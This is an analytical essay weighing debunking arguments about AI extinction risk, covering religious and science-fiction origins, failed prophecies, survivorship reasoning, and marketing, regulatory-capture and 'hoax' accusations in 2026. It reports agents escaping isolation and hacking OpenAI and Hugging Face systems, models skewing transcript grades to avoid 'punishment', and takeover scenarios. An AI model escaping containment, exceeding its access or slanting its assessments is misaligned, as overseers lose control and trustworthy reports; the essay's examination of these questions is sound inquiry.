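Questioning a source is reasonable when the source is the only evidence. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Most readers couldn't check this and had to rely on Coxon's position. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* fairly criticises journalists for hardly examining where such claims came from and for assuming that people who make a technology must know best. It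 also argues that the real counter-argument concerns how the claims are framed, not the numbers or probabilities. But a badly framed claim can still be true, and readers need the probabilities to judge whether AI will kill anyone.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, weighed the same testimony more carefully. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, defended Coxon against false claims about Coxon's career. Coxon had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic for about three years in total and could testify to what people there think, but Marcus saw no reason to treat Coxon as an authority on how machines would exterminate humanity.

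### The rapture of the nerds

Critics often call the singularity "the rapture of the nerds", after the belief that Christ will carry the faithful up to heaven. The comparison is now so familiar that deBoer, in *The Rage of the AI Guy*, can mention people "waiting for the AI rapture to arrive" without explaining the joke. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. The singularity promises what religions promise, including a superhuman being, a new age and an end to death.
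2. People want these things so much that they would believe in them whether or not they were coming.
3. Therefore belief in the singularity is no evidence that it will happen.

The philosopher Diane Proudfoot made a careful version of this argument in 2012. She compared the life as software that Kurzweil and Moravec promise with Jewish and Christian doctrines of resurrection. To explain the appeal of that promise, she drew on terror management theory, according to which people control their fear of death by holding on to beliefs that promise some form of immortality. Many people who repeat the joke about the rapture leave out her qualification that this explanation doesn't falsify the singularity hypothesis, just as it doesn't falsify religion.

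Proudfoot also argued that a software copy of someone's brain would not be that person. If it were, engineers could make two copies, A and B, and both would be the original person, so A and B would be the same person as each other. Yet A and B could live in different places, and somebody could delete A while B carried on. Defenders of copying can reply that survival matters more than strict identity, and that having two survivors is no worse than having one. The strength of Proudfoot's argument doesn't depend on whether anyone fears death. The argument also doesn't address most claims about the singularity, since machines could surpass people without anyone becoming immortal.

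Kurzweil's and Moravec's accounts of the singularity do resemble religion, as Geraci showed by comparing them with ancient apocalyptic texts. In *A Rapture of the Nerds?*, Paura finds an explicit doctrine of last things in transhumanism, the movement to enhance human beings through technology, but looks for points of opposition to Christianity as well as similarities.

The same argument is less convincing when critics use it against people who expect extinction. Fear of death might lead someone to believe in digital immortality, but it is a strange reason to believe that everyone will die within a decade. Religions threaten people with hell, but they also tell them how to be saved and let them look forward to being proved right. Yudkowsky and Soares expect nobody to survive to be proved right. According to Marcus, the New York Times Book Review dismissed their book as being like Scientology.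 Even if the resemblance is real, a reader would still need to know which step in the book's argument is mistaken.

It is also doubtful that the belief would have arisen whether or not it was true. A belief that comes only from a religious need should depend fairly little on what computers can do. But some of the best-known worriers became worried after seeing what computers could do. Hinton changed his mind in 2023, after decades of work on neural networks, most of them without public alarm. This makes religious longing a less convincing explanation, though it doesn't show that Hinton is right.

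### Robots from the cinema

The AI researcher Andrew Ng explains the fear partly by psychology. The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom* (2025), a letter by Ng, describes takeover scenarios as "based less on science than science fiction". Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* puts it more directly: everyone knows the scenario because it is a persistent theme of science fiction. The argument behind such remarks is:

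1. Films and novels have long shown machines turning on their makers.
2. People who grew up with these stories would find a machine takeover believable whether or not it could happen.
3. Therefore the fact that people find it believable is no evidence that it could happen.

This is sound as a warning about gut feelings. Someone whose only reason for fearing AI is a film has no good reason. But films can also make the danger seem sillier. In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, the tech critic Paris Marx tells readers who are reminded of a science-fiction blockbuster that they are right, and that they should treat the industry's warnings with caution. Rockets to the Moon appeared in fiction long before engineers built them, so resemblance to fiction is poor evidence either way.

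Persuasion's remark is evidence only about why the public recognises the scenario, and the claim that fiction produced specialists' beliefs needs separate evidence. Science fiction writers disagree about AI as much as anyone else. Vinge predicted the end of the human era, while Shahin Kaveh, a physicist who writes technically strict science fiction, has published a long case against extinction. The scenario in Yudkowsky and Soares's book also differs from those in films, where robots tend to rebel out of resentment and then lose. The machines in the book have no resentment, and they win.

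A better version of the complaint applies to storytelling in general. Each detail that a writer adds to a scenario makes it more vivid but less probable, because one more thing has to come true. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who accuses people worried about AI of a "bad epistemic habit" of adding one dubious assumption to another. The arithmetic supports Pinker up to a point. If a scenario needs five assumptions, and each has an 80% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold is about 33%. That is a serious objection to certainty of doom, but a one-in-three chance of extinction would still be alarming. And if several different chains of events lead to the same outcome, the total risk is higher than for any one of them. A critic who wants a much lower number has to say which assumptions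 are dubious and why, which means trying to refute the scenario rather than dismissing it because of its origin.

Persuasion proposes a different test, in which readers replace "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" and notice how much more plausible the story becomes. AI could help people make vaccines or deflect an asteroid. But the test wrongly implies that the two outcomes compete, since a technology can be very likely to save many lives and still carry a small risk of killing everyone.

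### Prophecies that failed

The argument from failed prophecy is about a track record, so it isn't purely a matter of origins. The American Conservative's *Will AI Kill Us All?* tells it as a life story. The writer hid under a school desk from Soviet missiles, then heard about nuclear winter, and then about a climate catastrophe that was always ten or twenty years away. Palladium adds pollution, the exhaustion of resources and overpopulation, and remarks that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply". The argument is:

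1. People have often predicted that technology would destroy civilisation, and it never has.
2. The prediction about AI is of the same kind.
3. Therefore the prediction about AI will probably fail as well.

An argument from failed prophecy is only as good as its list of past predictions. In *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, Shariatmadari (2025) cites Yudkowsky's claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". That prediction clearly failed, which counts against Yudkowsky's judgement about dates. Shariatmadari also mentions the economist Thomas Malthus, who expected population to outrun the food supply, and the Y2K bug, which people feared would crash computers at the start of 2000. Malthus underestimated how much farmers could grow. The Y2K case is less clear, because programmers had spent years repairing the software and nobody can test what would have happened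 without the repairs.

Nuclear war hardly belongs on a list of failed predictions. Few people who feared it said it would happen by a given year. They thought there was a substantial risk, and the weapons still exist. Climate scientists mostly predicted warming, which has happened, and few predicted extinction. If critics list only the boldest prediction about each danger, they will find a long series of failures.

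The list should also include warnings that came true. Yudkowsky and Soares point to leaded petrol and Chernobyl, dangers that people minimised until the damage was done. Both cases show that reassurances can be wrong, although neither threatened the whole species. Shariatmadari sensibly concludes that someone can be overconfident, inconsistent and a serial doom-monger and still be right.

A short list of failures also proves less than people tend to think. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened in *n* comparable trials, when nothing else is known. The estimate is

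1 / (*n* + 2).

Palladium lists four earlier technological doomsdays that didn't happen, but four failures are too few to justify dismissing a fifth prediction. Under Laplace's rule of succession, they give the fifth a 1/6 chance of coming true, or about 17%, which is higher than the 10% that alarmed people when Hubinger said it. It would take about a hundred comparable failures to bring the estimate below 1%. The 17% is not a suitable forecast, because it leaves out what else people know about AI.

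Whether AI belongs in the same class as the earlier dangers depends partly on how people escaped them. They had decades to respond to food shortages and scarce resources, and they did so by inventing things. They may be able to do this again if AI improves gradually, but human invention would work much less well if AI quickly became better than people at inventing and planning. The argument from failed prophecy is therefore stronger against predictions of slow change than against predictions of sudden change.

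Palladium's essay finds no popular fear of a technological apocalypse in the early Industrial Revolution. When Benjamin Franklin saw the first hot-air balloons, he hoped that air power would convince rulers of the folly of war. Even after the 1860s, when trains and electric light entered ordinary life, the closest thing was a worry among intellectuals that coal would run out. Palladium infers that some common pattern lies behind modern fears, apart from the merits of each one. But the timing has a simpler explanation. No machine in 1780 could have destroyed civilisation, while by the 1960s the nuclear powers probably could have, so people who judged by the evidence would also have begun to worry late.

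### Why survivors never observe an extinction

Unlike with other predictions, if a prediction of extinction comes true, nobody is left to record it. If civilisations on a thousand planets each ran a one-in-two risk of extinction every century, about 125 would survive three centuries. At a risk of one in a thousand, about 997 would survive. Historians on every surviving planet could truthfully write that all predictions of extinction had failed, so that fact alone wouldn't tell them which of the two risks their civilisation had faced.

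The belief that prophecies of extinction always fail has the same defect that a debunking argument is supposed to expose. People would hold this belief whether or not extinction was likely, because only survivors can hold any belief about it.

Philosophers disagree about how much this weakens the record. The safe group has about eight times as many survivors as the dangerous one. If people should reason as though picked at random from all survivors, their survival is some evidence that they live in the safe group. Others reply that people could only have found themselves on a surviving planet, so their survival is no evidence of which group they live in.

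Disasters short of extinction avoid the problem because they leave survivors to count them. If modern technology were very likely to kill everyone, one might expect it to have killed a tenth of humanity by now, and it hasn't. This is modestly reassuring about technologies people have lived with for decades, but it provides little evidence about machines more intelligent than people, which have never existed.

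### The assumptions behind the warnings

Some critics attack the premises of the belief rather than its history. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for unstated assumptions in academic writing about AI and existential risk. They searched two journal databases in September 2024 and found 233 entries. Removing duplicates and unsuitable papers left 81, and at least two of the three researchers read each one.

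Many of these papers define dangerous AI in terms of consciousness, sentience or self-awareness. In one, AI develops motives once it becomes aware of its own mortality. Bareis and colleagues object that such papers seldom explain how more computing power would produce a mind with experiences. That is a serious fault in any argument that depends on AI becoming conscious, but the objection doesn't apply to Chalmers's version of the intelligence explosion, which requires only abilities. A chess program, for example, can beat people without being aware of anything.

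Bareis and colleagues also distrust the numbers. One paper argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest, and another that language-model agents could help cut the risk of catastrophe to about 0.05%. According to Bareis and colleagues, such figures make speculation look precise and turn their authors into "experts". They are right that a number without a derivation deserves little trust. However, they conclude that these futures are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible outcomes that policymakers should put first. That is also a judgement of probability, and it is harder to check without a figure.

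Their most damaging finding is that almost none of the 81 papers discuss the chips, money, infrastructure and politics on which AI depends. An exception is a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that growth in AI will run into physical limits, more expensive hardware and falling research productivity. This directly challenges the idea of an intelligence explosion, because the feedback loop stops if each improvement requires far more resources than the last. The omission shows only that the papers are incomplete, and someone still has to measure how tight the constraints are.

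Even this review contains some debunking. The last item on its checklist for readers is whether authors have a personal, financial or political interest in drawing attention to AI, and it describes some papers' confidence as almost messianic. It also covers only journal articles, which leaves out AI 2027, Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and most of the blogs and books where people have made the case at length.

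### A reassessment from 2025, one year later

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, the management scholar Mohamed El Louadi (2025) compared those two works with what AI had done between 2023 and 2025, and found no sustained self-improvement, no strategic awareness and no lethal, intractable misalignment. El Louadi also calls the whole thesis an ideological distraction, but most of the paper consists of claims that readers can check, and some of them look very different a year later.

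El Louadi's best-known point is that nobody has observed an intelligence explosion in the sixty years since Good described one. Most of those years are irrelevant, because Good predicted an explosion once machines could design machines about as well as people can, and a believer in 1970 or 2010 would not have expected to see one yet. Only the last few years test his prediction, and El Louadi's point still holds for them. So far AI has sped up research that people direct, but there is no public example of a system that goes on improving itself without them.

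The related claim that humans originated every major advance in AI design is harder to assess now that AI does a growing share of the research. Sceptics also cannot claim that models only recombine what people have already worked out, since a model found the Navier–Stokes solution.

El Louadi's claim of smooth progress has held up less well. Scaling laws are formulas that predict how a model's errors shrink as its developers add computing power and data. As evidence against an explosion, El Louadi presents a chart of "observed" errors that follow these laws without any sudden change. El Louadi calculated these errors by applying a scaling law to the growth in computing power, rather than measuring them, so the line was bound to be smooth. METR (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, later calculated from OpenAI's figures that errors in predicting text had fallen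 about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. This doesn't prove that AI caused the acceleration, but El Louadi had treated the absence of any acceleration as evidence for the sceptics.

The argument from diminishing returns has a similar flaw. El Louadi reports that yearly spending rose from $52 billion to about $250 billion while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But scores on the test cannot exceed 100%. A model gaining 16 points a year would go from zero to full marks in under seven years and then gain nothing more, however capable it became. The falling gains mainly show that the test had become too easy. Spending did rise, though, and whether companies can keep that up is a real question.

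The claim that AI systems show no autonomous, strategic behaviour no longer holds without qualification. Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* describes how, in July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from one another in a training environment found ways to communicate and coordinate, escaped, and hacked OpenAI's own infrastructure and Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models. OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted the company. The agents killed nobody, so lethal misalignment remains unobserved, and one incident cannot show that the problem is intractable. But it would now be hard to maintain El Louadi's confidence that standard techniques were reducing serious failures year after year.

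At least one critic has publicly reconsidered an objection because of such evidence. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* had objected that Yudkowsky and Soares never establish that a capable AI must come to want things. When republishing the review in 2026, the writer added an account of an Anthropic experiment. The company asked models to grade transcripts and told them that a negative grade would lead to the author's "punishment". The models gave positive grades about 74% of the time, but only 3% of the time in a separate run where they were told that positive grades would lead to punishment. The writer thinks this may be an early sign of wanting. It could also be a habit of kindness that the models learned from human text. Either way, the grades reflected a consistent preference about outcomes when they should have depended only on the transcripts.

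### The step from superintelligence to extinction

Marcus's post of September 2026 depends much less on what AI can't do. He doesn't believe machines are superintelligent yet or trying to take over the world, but he expects superintelligence eventually and grants the motive for the sake of argument. He writes that somebody would still have to explain how motive and intelligence would lead to the death of every human being, and that he has never seen anyone do this with sophistication. He considers Yudkowsky and Soares's attempt the best available, but finds it weak and unconvincing.

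The usual reply to the question of how a superintelligence would defeat humanity is an analogy with chess. A beginner playing a grandmaster can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will do it, and people would be in the same position against a superintelligence. Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, rejects the analogy because a better plan is enough to win at chess, but in the physical world somebody also has to haul materials across continents, build factories and prepare attacks without anyone noticing. Kaveh complains that extinction scenarios spend tens of thousands of words on computer science and two or three vague paragraphs on the killing. His main target is the fatal ending of AI 2027, in which people get in the way of a superintelligence's factories and solar panels in 2030.

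This is a strong objection to the date. It is weaker against extinction at some later time, because a machine could wait while people built the factories for it, as they already build data centres. The July incident also shows that people could realistically fail to notice in time, at least with computers. If machines took permanent control but left people alive, that would still be an existential catastrophe, and the difficulty of killing everyone would be irrelevant. Marcus and Kaveh have shown that the last step needs its own argument. A review in Lawfare similarly finds that Yudkowsky and Soares's book leaves open how hard it is to align AI with human goals, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman one.

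### The same moves against sceptics

Writers who worry about AI also use debunking arguments. The futurist David Wood writes on dw2blog that people who loudly deny the danger are trying to cope with depression, because they find the thought of extinction within three to fifteen years too dreadful. He compares them to mourners who tell themselves that a dead friend has rejoined their grandparents in an afterlife.

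Wood's explanation may be true of some people. If fear would make them deny the danger whether or not it was real, their denial is evidence of neither safety nor danger. Wood's explanation also doesn't answer Kaveh's argument about supply chains, which a cheerful person could make equally well. Proudfoot uses fear of death to explain why some people believe in the singularity, and Wood uses it to explain why others refuse to believe in its dangers. An explanation that fits both groups can't show which one is mistaken.

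Shariatmadari makes better use of the same thought by applying it to readers. He reminds them that they have every incentive to disbelieve in their own extinction, and asks them to remember this when they assess Yudkowsky and Soares's arguments. Suspecting one's own motives is a reason to read more carefully, but it doesn't settle whether the arguments are right.

The argument from failed prophecy works against sceptics too. Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* collects predictions about the limits of language models. In 2022 Marcus had noticed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not work out how many trophies were on a table after someone added one to the two already there, and Pinker doubted that larger models would become generally smarter. GPT-4 solved such problems easily. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that then-current models could not infer that a person alive in the morning and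 the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and again doubted that progress would be rapid. Pinker has since admitted to underestimating how capable language models would become, according to a September 2026 Chinese news report, IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*.

Alexander's list is better evidence than most lists of failed doomsdays. The predictions all concern the same technology, they were tested within a few years, and people survived to see the results. Their failure justifies distrusting the next confident claim that AI has reached its limit. Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually, but sees no compelling reason to expect that to happen just below human ability.

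However, the list does not address Pinker's main remaining objection, which is that doomsday scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. A machine could be far better at arithmetic than anyone expected without wanting to dominate anybody. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that the machines in their book kill without any such desire.

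## Dismissal by motive: marketing, regulatory capture and hoax

Many people dismiss warnings about AI by asking what the speaker stands to gain. In September 2026, days after Jacob Coxon's resignation set off public alarm, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", urging companies and governments to slow AI development. Sam Altman and Elon Musk said they agreed. Critics on the left and the right suspected various ulterior motives.

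Some think the warnings are advertising, because a product that could end civilisation must be very powerful. Others suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. President Donald Trump called the danger a hoax and spoke of a conspiracy. People often merge these charges, although they imply different things about what the companies want. A company that warns in order to advertise would prefer governments to do nothing, while one that hopes to capture its regulator wants rules strict enough to hurt its rivals, and a conspiracy against AI would harm every company that sells it.

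In a 2021 essay, Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts exaggerated claims about a technology and turns them into warnings. Suppose a company boasts that its software can read people's emotions, and a campaigner warns that the software will put an end to private feelings. If the software hardly works, the campaigner has unintentionally helped to advertise it, and has gained nothing. Criti-hype is a mistake about what a technology can do, and need not involve a hidden motive. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* blurs the distinction between mistake and motive by introducing criti-hype as what people tell you "when they're selling something". Anyone who calls a warning criti-hype also has to show that the claims behind it are exaggerated. In 2023 a warning that AI would soon outdo mathematicians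 might have looked like criti-hype, but it no longer does.

### Warnings as advertising

The marketing argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A warning that AI could kill everyone implies that AI is, or soon will be, extraordinarily powerful.
2. Customers and investors will pay more for a technology they believe to be extraordinarily powerful.
3. Companies issue such warnings in order to profit from this belief.
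4. Therefore the warnings are no evidence that AI is dangerous.

The communication scholar Michael Serazio (2026) defends the first two premises in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. He argues that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that a machine able to wipe out civilisation can surely handle email. But he does not endorse the rest of the argument. He calls the warnings part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not", and accepts that the risks may also be real.

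Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that monitors automated decision-making, defends the third premise more firmly. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) begins with a meeting of the heads of several American cigarette companies at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953. They decided to ask for more research rather than fight the evidence against smoking directly, and other industries later copied them. According to Kayser-Bril, AI executives have a new strategy of drawing attention to enormous future dangers. Kayser-Bril argues that this makes present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small and suggests that only the makers of AI can control it.

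The evidence for this strategy is mostly a sequence of events. Official documents from the United States in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Musk and other executives signed the letter calling for a pause, but none of them paused their own work. That September, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, quoted the one-sentence statement on extinction and praised the voluntary rules that companies had drawn up in the United States. According to Kayser-Bril, von der Leyen pushed to weaken much of the Act some months later.

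This sequence makes it plausible that the warnings changed how politicians talked, but it is much weaker evidence of why the executives gave them. A company that sincerely wanted a pause might still refuse to stop alone, since its rivals would carry on and the danger would remain. Von der Leyen may have had other reasons for weakening the Act. Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives agreed on a plan at a secret meeting, and thinks they more likely noticed that the story worked and kept telling it.

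In an essay in Prospect, Philip Ball argues that the AI industry has cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose creations are beyond most people's understanding, so successfully that it now seems to believe the myth itself. This version of the argument doesn't require anyone to lie. On this view, enthusiasts and doomsayers have more in common than they seem to, because both proclaim the technology's awesome power. Ball makes a similar complaint about artificial general intelligence, the industry's term for AI that matches people at any cognitive task. He says its proponents leave out empathy and keep the abilities that engineers might achieve and companies could sell.

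Ball is right that both groups think AI is powerful, but this is a weak reason to doubt either. Supporters and opponents of nuclear weapons also agreed that the bombs were powerful.

There is some doubt about the second premise too. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and the empowerment of entrepreneurs. The companies pay to show AI organising book clubs and writing children's fan letters. If fear of extinction sold AI to the public, the advertisements would probably use it more. The argument is more convincing when applied to investors, who are buying a share of what AI may become, but it still needs evidence that the warnings influence them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, questions whether talk of existential risk causes hype and investment. It also suggests that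 technology executives dominate policy debates mainly because they already had power and money.

### What the warnings cost

The newsletter Big Technology replied to the marketing argument in September 2026, saying that AI was already unpopular in the United States and that politicians were using the researchers' warnings to demand hearings and pauses. A pause would hurt the companies just when they needed fast growth to justify their valuations and prepare to go public. The newsletter concluded that the warnings, if meant as marketing, were a massive failure. It added that the people who speak out may benefit from podcasts, book deals and jobs in campaign groups, although this doesn't invalidate what they say.

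Share prices provided a partial test of the claim that talk of danger makes investors more eager to own AI. If it did, prices should have risen after Amodei's essay. On September 14, the first day of trading after the essay, Nvidia's shares fell 3%, AMD's 4% and Intel's 6%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). SoftBank, which owns part of OpenAI, fell 11%. Business Standard's *Global AI stocks fall as industry chiefs call for slowing development* (2026) reported that an index of chip companies was down 5.1% that day.

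The test is only partial because the fall came after a call to slow down, not just a warning. Investors might like to hear that AI is dangerously powerful but dislike hearing that companies will build less of it. The biggest losers were also mostly suppliers. A laboratory that trains fewer models buys fewer chips, so a slowdown that hurts Nvidia could save Anthropic money. One analyst told the Los Angeles Times that a pause in developing new models would not materially slow growth, because companies could go on selling the models they had.

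Anthropic, the company most associated with the warnings, went public in November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to the conservative blog Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). This counts against the claim that a company could only lose by giving such warnings. It doesn't show that the warnings raised the valuation, since Anthropic was also growing very quickly.

A better reply to the marketing argument is that many people who warn about AI have no product to sell. Ball himself mentions Nick Bostrom, whose book appeared in 2014, and the physicist Stephen Hawking. Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. I. J. Good was worried in the 1990s, when no company sold anything like today's AI. A critic can answer that companies spread the ideas of sincere outsiders because those ideas are good for business. That may be true, but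 it would explain why the warnings spread widely, not why people first came to believe them.

### Rules that keep competitors out

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes the economist George Stigler's classic theory of regulatory capture, in which an industry usually acquires its own regulation and the rules work mainly for its benefit. Capture need not involve corruption. It is more likely where technology changes quickly, companies know much more than officials do, and a few companies hold most of the resources, all of which are true of AI.

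Regulatory capture can protect large companies because many of the costs of regulation are fixed. Suppose testing and auditing a model costs $50 million. That is 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year, but half for one that takes in $100 million. The large company may therefore gain from a rule it also has to obey. The financial analyst Gil Luria told the Los Angeles Times that Anthropic and OpenAI had grown big enough both to encourage regulation and to control what it looks like.

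The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* applies this argument to "We Must Pace the Frontier". Amodei had proposed that outside evaluators work permanently inside each leading AI company, that companies and democratic governments coordinate the pace of development, and that the United States seek an agreement with China. The article predicts that heavy rules would stifle new companies and might also restrict models that anyone can download, which could become Anthropic's most serious competitors. It also points to personal ties between Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems and investigated the July break-in at Hugging Face. METR has received money from the foundation Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister.

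In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the political communication scholar Dave Karpf reaches a similar conclusion, though he believes Amodei means what he says. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf objects that banks accept supervisors only because the government requires them. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators with the same skills earned a fifth of that, many would eventually apply to work for the company they were evaluating. Karpf compares the likely result to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron.

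Karpf thinks the proposals are too weak and wants government enforcement. The American Conservative warns that they would be too strict for newcomers. Kayser-Bril thinks companies use talk of extinction to avoid regulation altogether. These accounts can be reconciled, because a company might want to avoid expensive rules about discrimination while welcoming rules about future models. But they lead to different predictions about particular laws, so anyone who thinks a company is following a selfish strategy should say in advance which laws it will support.

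There is also evidence against the capture argument. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central government regulator for AI, observes that in recent decades technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that keep out competitors and have more often exploited existing rules. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a column in The New Indian Express, notes that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March 2026 and remarks that companies don't usually capture a regulator that is punishing them.

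Events in Washington in 2026 fit poorly with the claim of regulatory capture. In May, Trump cancelled the signing of an order under which companies would have voluntarily submitted new models to the government up to 90 days before release. The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls* attributes the cancellation to calls from Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, an investor and former White House adviser on AI. In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a new body to set safety standards, and Amodei supported the proposal. According to TRT Haber's *Musk ve Zuckerberg yapay zeka düzenleme planlarını geciktirmek için Trump ile görüştü*, Musk, Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang told Trump privately that such a body would concentrate power in a few companies and stifle competition.

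The three executives may have been right about regulatory capture. Constantin (2026) reported in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* that industry, not government, would have run either of the regulators being considered. But the executives also had an interest in defeating the plan, since they had already committed hundreds of billions of dollars to AI infrastructure, as Duprey (2026) notes in *Gang of 3*. The capture argument is supposed to protect the public from powerful companies, but here it was useful to such companies because they wanted no new regulator.

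### Trump's "hoax"

In posts on September 14, Trump went further than any of these critics. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world or destroying humanity as a hoax, and described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. Basu's *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026) describes how Trump also phoned Huang that day, while Huang was being interviewed on stage in Los Angeles, and assured the audience that "the robots will not be taking over".

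The posts contain some reasoning. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". He claimed that only China was happy about the campaign against AI, because a slowdown would make America lose its lead. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. He compared the alarm to climate change, his two impeachments and the investigation of his 2016 campaign's links with Russia, all of which he also calls hoaxes.

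The comparison with earlier accusations has no bearing on AI, even for readers who agree with Trump about Russia. The remark about a strong president undermines the charge of a hoax, since a harmless technology wouldn't need a guardrail. China's potential gain is a serious reason to worry about slowing down alone, but it would not make the danger unreal. Chinese state media were not visibly happy either, and each side explained Amodei's essay as helping a rival country. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Global Times, which described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

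Companies normally resist regulation, but here they were asking for it. Trump's question about the history of business and the critics' charge of regulatory capture both start from this oddity. The Democratic politician Rahm Emanuel claimed that no industry had ever asked for regulation. PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026) corrects him with the example of nineteenth-century railways, which used federal rules to guarantee their profits. This example rebuts Emanuel's claim but doesn't fully answer Trump, who asked about regulation that would ruin the companies requesting it.

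The two explanations contradict each other. According to the capture argument, the executives want regulation because it will make them richer. Trump says it would bankrupt them, so their request makes no business sense and something else must be behind it. Both explanations leave out the simpler possibility that the executives believe the danger is real. If strict rules would bankrupt Anthropic, as Trump claims, Amodei's request for them is strong evidence that he is sincere.

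Trump's allies added details to the alleged plot. Sacks has described a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden administration officials. He and his fellow podcasters suggested that the September alarm was a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation, connected with the elections and with competition from open-source AI. People who fear AI do fund and employ one another, and Coxon's post may have had help. But coordination is normal in politics, even among campaigners for true causes. The theory also doesn't easily explain why some people inside the White House wanted more oversight. They included Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, according to 정 (2026), in *젠슨황·머스크, AI 빅3 주도 '민간 감독 기구' 설립 무산시켜*, which summarises reporting by the Wall Street Journal.

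Two weeks after the posts, Trump invited the industry's leaders to lunch. The Korea Times' *Trump touts AI boss pledge to self-regulate* (2026) quotes him as saying afterwards, "They're going to police themselves." The leaders, including Amodei and Huang, signed an accord that asks each company to monitor its models for loss of alignment and for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and to have an outside auditor check its controls. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the accord sets no penalties and doesn't say who will choose the auditors. Someone who feared extinction would want much more than these commitments, but there would be little reason to want even these if the danger seemed a complete hoax.

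### The sceptics' interests

The argument for distrusting AI warnings from people with a financial interest also applies to reassurances. Huang has called doomsday scenarios totally unfounded. Nvidia's yearly revenue rose from $130.5 billion to $215.9 billion as AI companies bought its chips, according to International Business Times Australia's *Nvidia Shares Slide 3.15% as Industry Calls to Slow AI Development*. A slowdown would threaten those sales. Nvidia was also reportedly discussing investing up to $10 billion in Anthropic, so Huang had an interest in the success of the company whose warnings he rejected.

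Start-up investors lose if governments favour large companies. Marc Andreessen, who puts his p(doom) at zero, claims that Biden officials told him not to fund AI start-ups because the field would belong to two or three big companies working with the government. Trump also has interests in AI. The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* reports that he spent millions of dollars on shares in companies pursuing AI, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, and that he has promoted a $500 billion AI building project.

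The risk researcher Seth Baum (2018), in *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool*, defines politicised scepticism as public doubt meant to achieve something other than a better understanding of the subject. Like Kayser-Bril, he used the example of the tobacco industry, but he drew the opposite lesson. He thought companies developing superintelligence might pay to spread doubt about its dangers, as tobacco and fossil fuel companies had done about their products.

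In 2018 Baum found only hints that scepticism about superintelligence served other purposes. Some AI researchers seemed to play down superintelligence to protect the reputation of their field, which had lost funding in the 1970s after making grand predictions. Steven Pinker's scepticism seemed to support a larger story about human progress. Zuckerberg and Eric Schmidt, then a senior figure at Google's parent company, had commercial reasons to make software look safe. Baum called these explanations conjecture and took no side on whether the sceptics were right.

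He also thought politicised doubt about superintelligence could work better than doubt about tobacco's harms. The computer scientists best placed to assess superintelligence often work for companies that hope to build it, whereas the agronomists who grow tobacco don't study whether it causes cancer. Nobody can settle the question by experiment in advance, and some of the companies own the platforms on which people discuss it.

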